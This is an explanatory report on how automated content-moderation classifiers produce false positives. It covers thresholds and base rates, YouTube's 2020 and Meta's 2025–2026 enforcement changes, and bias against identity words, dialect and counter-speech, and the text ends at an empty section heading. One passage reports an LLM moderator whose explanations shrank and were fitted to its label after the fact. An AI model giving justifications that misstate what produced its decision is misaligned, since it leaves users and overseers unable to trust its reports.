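# How automated trust-and-safety classifiers fail: false positives, unexplained decisions and weak appeals

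## How automated enforcement works, from a post to a penalty

Trust and safety is the common name for the teams, rules and tools that an online service uses against abuse, fraud and illegal content. The phrase comes from online commerce, where eBay used it in 1999 for a programme meant to help strangers trade. Social networks, dating sites, app stores and AI services later adopted it. Their trust-and-safety staff write rules, look for fake accounts and scams, remove posts and report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software does most of the daily sorting, much of it with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post or an account is to break a given rule. Classifiers also flag people who broke no rule. Often the service cannot tell those people why they were flagged, and its appeal process does not correct the mistake.

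Platforms turned to software because of the volume of posts. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to *How technology detects violations*, a 2023 page by Meta, which owns both. Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of human reviewers at a little over 15,000. If people posted only one billion items a day, each reviewer would have to check about 67,000 of them, or more than two a second through an eight-hour shift.

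According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company at first relied on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed. Reviewers spent most of their time on these reports, many of which concerned trivial or plainly innocent posts. By October 2023, for most types of violation, Meta's software was finding more than 90% of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes posts that were wrongly removed.

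The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in April 2020 that the automation that platforms were rushing to adopt during the pandemic had to be temporary. Six years later its staff had dropped that hope, as the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) shows.

### From upload to score

Suppose a user uploads a screenshot of a headline about public health, with a line of comment above it. A typical system first runs the checks that need the least computing, starting with hash matching. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the image, or hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of material already known to be illegal or against the rules. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so re-saving the picture in another format prevents a match. A perceptual hash is computed from a shrunken, simplified version of the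 picture, so it can still match after small edits, but two unrelated pictures can have the same hash. For that reason, and because attackers can exploit the method, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people check possible matches.

Similar images can mean different things. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three images: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with the computer's menu bar showing, and a near-identical copy in which two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching removes all three, including the accurate one, while strict matching may miss the screenshot. Meta warns that technology set too aggressively would remove "millions of non-violating posts".

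How a service should respond when an upload matches a hash on its list depends partly on whether anyone has verified that hash. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers intimate images shared without consent. Under the draft, a service should review the upload the first time one matches an unverified hash. For other matches, it may remove the image immediately if it has enough confidence in its technology. A wrong entry in the list would cause the same error for every copy of the image, and the draft asks services to take reasonable steps to remove entries they find to be wrong.

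If the screenshot matches nothing, a trained classifier scores it. Engineers train the classifier on posts that people have labelled, and it learns whatever patterns separate the violations from the rest. At Meta, the classifier only makes a prediction. A separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people), sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone.

An automated system acts on a post when its score exceeds a threshold. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a working system that screens posts for low quality. The model produces one raw number for "yes", meaning the post is low quality, and one for "no", and the score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). Raw numbers of 2 and 0 give a score of 0.88. Posts above the threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass, though staff audit a sample of them. The operator sets the threshold to keep the share of bad posts that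 pass within a target.

*PinSieve* uses its score only to choose what people review. Systems that also punish automatically need a second cut-off. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse this design in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.95, for example, the system would leave posts below 0.2 alone, remove those above 0.95 and send the rest to a reviewer. Widening the middle band improves accuracy but takes more of reviewers' time, so its width depends on the budget for review as well as a judgment about risk. In their simulations, extra review eventually adds very little accuracy.

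### Detectors that read the policy or watch the account

A trained classifier learns its rule from examples, so changing the rule usually requires new labels and retraining. Large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, can take the rule as text instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in research at Meta. The model receives instructions, the written policy and the post, along with the user's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It returns a chain of reasoning, a label (violation or not) and a probability. Engineers again apply a threshold to the probability.

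The model's reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model produces a probability, so the scores bunch near 0 and 1. This makes the probability less useful than it looks, because a threshold has few borderline cases to separate. To address this, Liu and colleagues sample several chains of reasoning for the same post and combine the results.

A model's fluent explanation is weak evidence of what produced its label. In one study, when a model was rewarded only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly fitted its justifications to the label after the fact. Moderation also has no "safety compiler", according to the study, that could check the reasoning steps the way a compiler checks code for errors.

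The fourth kind of detector looks at the account rather than the post. It may use the speed of posting, sudden changes of location, billing details that do not match, or links to accounts already known for fraud. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a system that checks names, profile details and posting patterns to find accounts impersonating public figures. Meta credits it with an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation. User reports cover only the impostors that people notice, and they don't show how many genuine accounts the system flagged. The account of the user with the screenshot could therefore look suspicious even if none of its posts broke a rule.

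### The review queue and the penalty

The screenshot joins a queue if its score falls in the uncertain band. Meta orders its queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A mild post with a dozen views may wait a long time.

Human moderators never see some posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models the review of tweets separately for each language. Software ranks the tweets by score, and moderators start at the top and review as many as they have time for. As a hypothetical example, 100 moderators who each check 50 posts an hour for eight hours would review 40,000 posts, or 0.5% of the total if people wrote 8 million that day in that language. Reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the model, so it can repeat their consistent mistakes.

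Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person was involved in a moderation decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) infers this from timing on Bluesky, a social network that attaches public labels to posts. Labels that arrive at scale within seconds are probably automated, while those that take hours or days suggest human review. Takedown orders and labels for threats and rudeness seem to involve more human work. This is a reasonable guess, but an automated check that ran late would also look like human work.

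Removal is often only the first consequence. Depending on the severity and context of the post, Meta may also record the violation as a strike, which counts towards heavier penalties (Meta, *Counting strikes*). The first strike usually brings a warning, and later ones bring longer restrictions (Meta, *Restricting accounts*). For the most serious violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, Meta disables the account after one violation. Demotion can be the hardest penalty to notice, and people call it a shadow ban when a service reduces a user's visibility without telling them.

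### Counting the mistakes

A detector can fail by flagging an innocent post, which is a false positive, or by missing a violation, which is a false negative. The table shows a hypothetical classifier's results for 1,000 posts, 50 of which break a rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 19 (false positives) | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 931 | 941 |
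| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all posts that are violations before the system flags anything: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the system flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations: 40 of 59, or about 68%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the system flags: 19 of 950, or 2%.

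The 19 wrongly flagged posts are 2% of the innocent posts and 32% of the flagged ones. A company could truthfully publish either number, and a reader who sees "2% error" may well think that only 2% of flagged posts are innocent. The gap between the two percentages widens as violations become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the system acts on fewer posts and misses more violations. Under Ofcom's draft, services that use perceptual hashes should strike "an appropriate balance" between the two, considering the share of their matches that are false positives. They should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they struck it. The draft sets no numerical target. According to Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026),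 a service that tunes its matching towards recall will probably need more human review, unless it has another technology to verify the matches.

### What "wrong" means

Every number in the table depends on someone's judgment of which posts really break the rule, and that person could use at least three standards.

Platforms generally use their own rules. Liu and colleagues explain that policy makers at Meta label a few hundred examples to define the "ground truth", and expert reviewers then learn to label the same way. An accuracy figure based on those labels measures agreement with the company's policy staff.

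The law sets a different standard from a platform's rules. In Ofcom's draft, intimate image abuse means content that amounts to an offence under named English or Scottish statutes, so a false positive is a flagged picture that breaks none of those laws, even if it breaks the platform's rules on nudity. Ofcom's guidance also counts an illegal image as a false negative only if the technology, as currently configured, was meant to detect it. On that wording, a new image whose hash isn't on any list would not count as a miss, although the person in it would surely consider it one.

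Another standard is the judgment of a reasonable reader. If a service bans all nudity, removing a museum's photograph of a marble nude is correct under its rules, but no law requires the removal and most people would find it silly. An insult can be lawful and within the rules but still something most readers would want removed. Because these standards can easily conflict, the sections below state which one applies to each error.

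### The case for automation

The simplest argument for automation is speed. Ofcom's draft asks services to check new uploads before users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards, which human reviewers could not manage on a large platform. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) also cites new legislation that requires services to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. Regulators are also asking for more automation. Ofcom's *Online Safety* statement recommends hash matching for terrorism content and promises a consultation on detecting a broader range of harms.

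Automation also reduces moderators' exposure to disturbing material. Moderators who spend their days on graphic violence and child abuse imagery have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. With hash matching, once someone has confirmed what a picture shows, fewer people need to look at the copies. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists reduced exposure among the potential benefits of language models. The Board, which Meta set up to review its hardest content decisions, also hopes for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

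Meta's claims about accuracy are harder to weigh. The company says that in early tests its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and cut mistakes by over 60%. Its broader figures are more modest. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Without the human error rate, outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the software makes, and despite a better average, it could still do worse in a particular language or on a particular type of rule.

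Meta has acted quickly on these results. Language models have already replaced half of its human review requests, and the company plans to replace nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said Meta's main motive was to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies. Critics inside the company said the change was going too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, but Meta rejects this criticism too.

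In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed Meta's plans in March 2026 but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

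## How thresholds and rare violations produce false accusations

On real platforms, far fewer than 5% of posts break any given rule. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech, based on native speakers' labels for 540,000 tweets. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. When violations are this rare, a classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

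### Why most flags can be wrong

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, all written as fractions. Out of N posts, N × b break the rule, and the classifier correctly flags N × b × r of them. The remaining N × (1 − b) posts are innocent, and it wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

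precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose people publish one billion posts, 0.05% of them break a rule, and the classifier has 90% recall. The classifier catches 450,000 of the 500,000 violations. The number of innocent posts it flags depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Violations flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450,000 | 9,995,000 | 4% |
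| 0.1% | 450,000 | 999,500 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450,000 | 99,950 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 450,000 | 9,995 | 98% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier passes 999 of every 1,000 innocent posts, yet about 69 of every 100 people it flags did nothing wrong. A moderator who read the 0.1% as the chance that a flagged user is innocent would underestimate that chance by a factor of nearly 700.

With the same recall and 0.1% false-positive rate, precision would be about 72% for violations as common as hateful tweets and 18% for those as rare as violent hate speech. So a classifier that works acceptably for one rule may be wrong about most of the posts it flags for a more serious but rarer offence.

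The table holds recall at 90%, which would take a better classifier each time, because raising the threshold also lowers recall. In the study of tweets, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. Flagging the tweets with the top 3.2% of scores would catch about half of the hateful ones, but only about one flagged tweet in 22 would be hateful. The researchers also tried GPT-5.1, a large language model, which reached high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may do better, though the researchers point out that human annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as hate.

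Small false-positive rates also add up for individuals. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who writes 1,000 innocent posts a year will get an average of one wrongful flag a year. If errors were randomly distributed across posts, that person would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag in the year, or about 10% at a rate of 0.01%. But errors aren't random, and a person whose posts resemble violations in some way will get many flags while most users get none.

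Human review is the usual remedy. If reviewers checked all 1.45 million flags in the 0.1% case and correctly judged 95% of both violating and innocent posts, they would confirm 427,500 violations and wrongly uphold about 50,000 flags. This would raise precision from 31% to almost 90%. If the billion posts arrived in one day, checking the flags for this one rule would take more than 3,600 reviewers, each handling 400 posts a day. The calculation also relies on the optimistic assumption that posts the software misclassifies are no harder than usual for people to judge.

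### Where to set the threshold

The threshold sets how likely a violation must be before the system acts on a post. The right threshold depends on how much harm is done by acting on an innocent post compared with missing a violation. Precision is measured across all flagged posts, so it doesn't show how likely a violation is in the posts that barely meet the threshold.

Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a missed violation C_FN. Suppose the classifier's score is calibrated, meaning that among posts with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% really are violations. If a post has probability p of being a violation, then acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because that is the chance that the post is innocent times the harm of punishing it. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges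 to:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad, it should be 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the harm assigned to both mistakes doesn't change the threshold. We can also work out the ratio from the threshold. A company that removes posts only above 0.9 is acting as though one wrongful removal were as bad as nine misses, whether or not anyone there has put it that way.

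If scores are calibrated, precision can't fall below the threshold, because every post scoring above 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of being a violation. But scores are often badly calibrated. Engineers may train a classifier on examples of which half are violations, since it would learn little from a set with one violation in 2,000. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in the training set. In live traffic with a base rate of 0.05%, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 2,000, or a probability of roughly 0.45%. A team that forgot to correct for this would think that posts just above its threshold were very likely violations, when nearly all of them were innocent.

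Even when a classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, people will disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Take a message that may show an adult grooming a child. A miss can leave the child with the abuser, and no later correction undoes that. A platform also can't wait for someone to complain, because the child may not understand what is happening and people who trade abuse images don't report each other. Meta's systems found more than 97% of the 33.2 million pieces of child-exploitation content the company acted on in the first half of 2026 before any user reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts over 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children made to the American clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025,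 a category that includes children in apparent imminent danger. By comparison, a platform can put a wrongly removed holiday photo back up. Someone who considers a miss fifty times as bad as a wrongful removal should want the system to act once the probability of a violation reaches about 2%, and should accept that most posts near that threshold will be innocent.

The free-expression case starts from a different kind of post, such as an angry comment about immigration. If the system misses a violation here, readers can answer it, mute its author or report it. If it removes a lawful comment, the author loses a say in the argument and readers lose the chance to consider it. Restoring a post about a protest a week later doesn't recover the audience it lost. Other users may start to avoid the subject, and error counts don't include the posts they never write. Wrongful removals can also hurt the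 people the rules are meant to protect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2025), pointed to reports that Meta's mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. On this view, a threshold of 0.9 or higher is reasonable.

One person can hold both positions, since they concern different posts. The harder conflict is over a single rule, where two people may agree that a post has a 40% chance of breaking it, but one wants it removed and the other wants it left up. More data about the post's meaning might change the probability, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh injury to a child against silencing a speaker. A better classifier would help by leaving fewer posts with the middling probabilities that people dispute.

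The right threshold also depends on the penalty. Hiding a post for an hour does little harm to an innocent user, but disabling their account or reporting them to the police does a great deal. A threshold that makes sense for removing a suspicious image may therefore be far too low for accusing the person who uploaded it. The right threshold can also depend on the audience. Meta still hides bullying from teenagers proactively, even though it now relies more on user reports for less severe violations among adults.

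### YouTube without its reviewers, 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Normally its software flagged possible violations and people checked them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), those people cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter. With far fewer of them working, YouTube chose to "cast a wider net" and let the software remove videos without review, rather than detect fewer violations.

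The figures for the quarters before and after the change come mostly from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the reinstatement rates come from YouTube.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

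Removals nearly doubled while reinstatements almost quadrupled. The share of removals that led to an appeal stayed just under 3%, so the higher reinstatement rate probably reflects worse decisions rather than a greater tendency to appeal. However, some of the reinstated videos came from appeals filed in an earlier quarter, according to a reposted Verge story.

It is much less clear how many videos YouTube wrongly removed. The 161,000 reinstatements are 1.4% of removals, but nobody appealed 97% of removals. If those were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have wrongly removed about 5.7 million videos. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the true number could still be many times 161,000.

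YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the removed videos were innocent ones of dares and challenges. Under the cost rule, this is the right choice for someone who thinks misses in these areas are especially harmful. YouTube also reduced the harm from false positives by assigning more staff to appeals and giving no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident they broke its rules. The number of channels it removed stayed at about two million.

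Of the videos removed that quarter, 44% had no views and over 70% had fewer than ten, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). Such early removal is a real benefit when a video breaks the rules, but it also means the software can take down an innocent video before almost anyone has watched it.

Facebook also lost many of its reviewers, but its removals mostly fell. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reported that removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%. Hate speech removals rose, which Facebook credited to better automated detection, and on Instagram they went from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million, AdExchanger reported. Neither company had found a way to moderate without people, and by September 2020 YouTube was bringing more reviewers back, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan,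 told the Financial Times (summarised in Tubefilter, 2020).

### Meta's change of course, 2025–2026

Five years later Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had already written in a blog post quoted by Northeastern University that "our error rates are too high". In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, announced that the company would reduce automated enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large-scale spam.

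Meta kept looking proactively for illegal and high-severity content, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. It turned off some systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removal. It also used large language models as a second check on some posts.

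Meta changed its rules at the same time. In a statement that Tech Policy Press published, Kaplan said it was dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. FIRE, an American free-speech group, said the plans aligned very well with its own proposals. EFF also supported less reliance on automated flagging, but objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively, in particular by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The simultaneous changes make the results hard to interpret, because removing the same post could be correct in 2024 and wrong in 2025 even if the classifier had not changed.

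Meta's later reports cover both mistakes and prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. Among the categories for which Meta described changes, prevalence changed the most for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | What Meta reported about mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change in prevalence |
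|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals may be wrong | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new reviewer training and labelling |
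| Q4 2025 | Steady, except for a brief bug that more than doubled false positives | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The American figures are totals of mistakes, and a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more careful. If removals fall by half and one in seven is still wrong, mistakes also fall by half. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

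Precision is a better test because it is a share of removals. An error rate of 10–20% in December 2024 corresponds to precision of 80–90%, and by mid-2026 precision was 91–92%. The error rate may have fallen only slightly or by more than half, and Meta hasn't said whether it made the earlier estimate in the same way. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the newer figures come from samples of posts the company acted on, which reviewers label again under Meta's policies. The figures cover most of its enforcement. Precision also doesn't measure missed violations, so a company could raise it by removing only the most obvious violations.

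Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also states that less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter was removed in error. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports the same result as counts of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together they come to over half a million wrongful removals a day, six to nine months after Meta announced its changes.

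Meta says that the prevalence of harmful content stayed about the same in most areas. The one clear exception in the table is violent and graphic content on Facebook, which was about three times as prevalent by mid-2026 as at the end of 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the changes it made to reduce mistakes. The published figures don't show how much of the total rise those changes caused, because Meta also changed how reviewers label its samples and later cited world events. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March 2025. Adult nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement. Better detection can sometimes reduce misses without a matching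 rise in errors, and overall precision on Facebook held at about 91%.

Outside researchers found a much sharper rise in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Abusive comments rose from roughly 24,000 to 78,000, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*.

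The researchers used language models to find the abuse, so the base-rate problem could affect their own work. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports an accuracy of about 79% after manual checks. That can't be the accuracy over all eight million comments, because 21% of them would be about 1.7 million errors, many times the roughly 102,000 comments counted as abusive. More likely it describes a checked sample containing a lot of abuse. If about a fifth of the flagged comments were innocent in both periods, the count would still have tripled. The cause of the increase is more doubtful, because the second period was also the start of a new presidency, and more or angrier comments would have raised the count under the old rules too.

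The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress on Facebook, The Jerusalem Post reported. Meta denies that its 2025 policy changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to the newspaper's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta's prevalence figures can't settle the dispute. They average over everything people view, so a surge on a hundred politicians' pages would barely change them, and they exclude insults the new rules allow.

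## How classifiers misread language, dialect and context

Some of the patterns a classifier learns from its training examples have nothing to do with the rule it enforces. If the abusive comments in those examples often contain the word "gay", the classifier can flag an innocent comment just because it contains that word. Similar errors occur with dialects, reclaimed slurs, quotations and photographs that show a lot of skin. Collecting more posts from the same sources doesn't fix this, because the new posts contain the same patterns.

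### Identity words

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, developed a classifier for "toxic" comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

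The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. In a separate sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share held in the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). With so few non-toxic examples, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word as evidence of toxicity.

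To measure the effect, the researchers wrote templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". They filled these with a wide range of identity words to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The false-positive rate should have been about the same for every word, but it varied widely. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected words innocently, and retrained the classifier. The differences in false-positive rates shrank by 29%, and the classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The fix took little effort, but it left most of the gap in place and only works for words that someone has already listed.

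Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that removes every comment that scores above a threshold would make it harder to talk about being gay. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, innocent comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others.

### Dialect

Adding examples of innocent speech to a classifier's training data won't help if the people who label them think they are offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of this in two collections of tweets, labelled by crowdworkers, that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. They used software to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them.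 Tweets that seemed to be in this dialect were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection and "abusive" in the other.

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26% of African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English.

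Yet the first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94% against 88%. The two sets of figures are consistent only if the workers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive. The classifier could therefore match most of their labels by flagging nearly every tweet in the dialect. A company that compared only accuracy between groups might conclude that its system worked better for Black users.

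The pattern also appeared in new data, a set of tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive as a white author's. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which the researchers did not test.

Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used scoring tool, made the same kind of mistake. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although the two sentences mean the same thing and speakers of the dialect don't consider the first one toxic.

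Sap and colleagues also tested whether giving labellers more information about a tweet changed their judgments. Without extra information, 42.5% of judgments on African American English tweets were that the tweet could offend someone. When the instructions named the likely dialect and asked labellers to consider it, the share fell to 33.1%. Some labellers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same, so the original classifiers had partly learned how much their labellers knew about the speaker. Both classifiers were simple by current standards, and their error rates don't describe today's systems. However, labels from readers who don't know a dialect could cause errors in a much better model too.

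### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Some people use slurs about their own group in a friendly way, and people who oppose hate speech often quote it. Both kinds of post contain the words that a classifier has learned to treat as strong evidence of a violation.

Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2020) to test for such mistakes. It has 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups, each testing how a classifier handles one use of language. Five trained annotators judged every text, and the team kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label, so the remaining cases are clear to a reasonable reader. The table shows how often two commercial tools, Perspective and Sift Ninja, wrongly flagged texts as hateful.

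| Innocent text | Perspective | Sift Ninja |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 96% | 4% |
| Quotes hate in order to condemn it | 84% | 20% |
| Uses a reclaimed slur | 72% | 81% |
| Praises a group ("I love [identity]") | 46% | 0% |
| Mentions a group neutrally | 16% | 0% |
| Swears without hatred | 2% | 0% |

Perspective nearly always flagged negated statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die", which share most of their words with hateful sentences. It correctly passed 98% of the innocent swearing, so it wasn't just matching bad words. A likely explanation is that harmless swearing is common in training data, while reclaimed slurs and negated threats are rare. Sift Ninja had far fewer false positives in the table, mainly because it flagged very little. It caught only 9% of the hateful texts, compared with about 90% for Perspective, and it still flagged most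 reclaimed slurs.

The team also tested two classifiers trained on the same tweet collections that Sap's group had examined. Both misclassified most of the reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, and one flagged 79% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [identity]". These percentages don't measure how much real counter-speech platforms remove, because the researchers wrote the texts to be difficult. A good result would rule out only the weaknesses that the test covers.

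More recent commercial tools make some of the same mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and innocent content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, but missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Raising the threshold for flagging content can't fix both problems, because a coded insult may score lower than a sincere post about being Black. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better advice on setting thresholds and to be more open about their services' limits.

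Linguists distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who writes "they are scum" uses the insult, while someone who writes "stop saying they are scum" only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that teaching language systems this distinction reduces wrongful flags. They also warn that people can exploit it. A person can repeat an insult while pretending only to quote it, or use counter-speech to harass political opponents, and a system that excuses quotation would let more of this through.

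A similar confusion probably explains why TikTok removed a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, in early 2026. In the video, one of its fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok cited "violent and criminal behaviour", a category that covers threats and the glorification of violence. TikTok said its automated systems had identified the violation. Full Fact suspects that they reacted to keywords or to the subject, though outsiders can't check this. TikTok rejected the charity's appeal and lifted the strike only after someone at Full Fact completed a quiz about the rules. It restored the video after Full Fact published its account, and called the removal a moderation error.

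### Smaller languages

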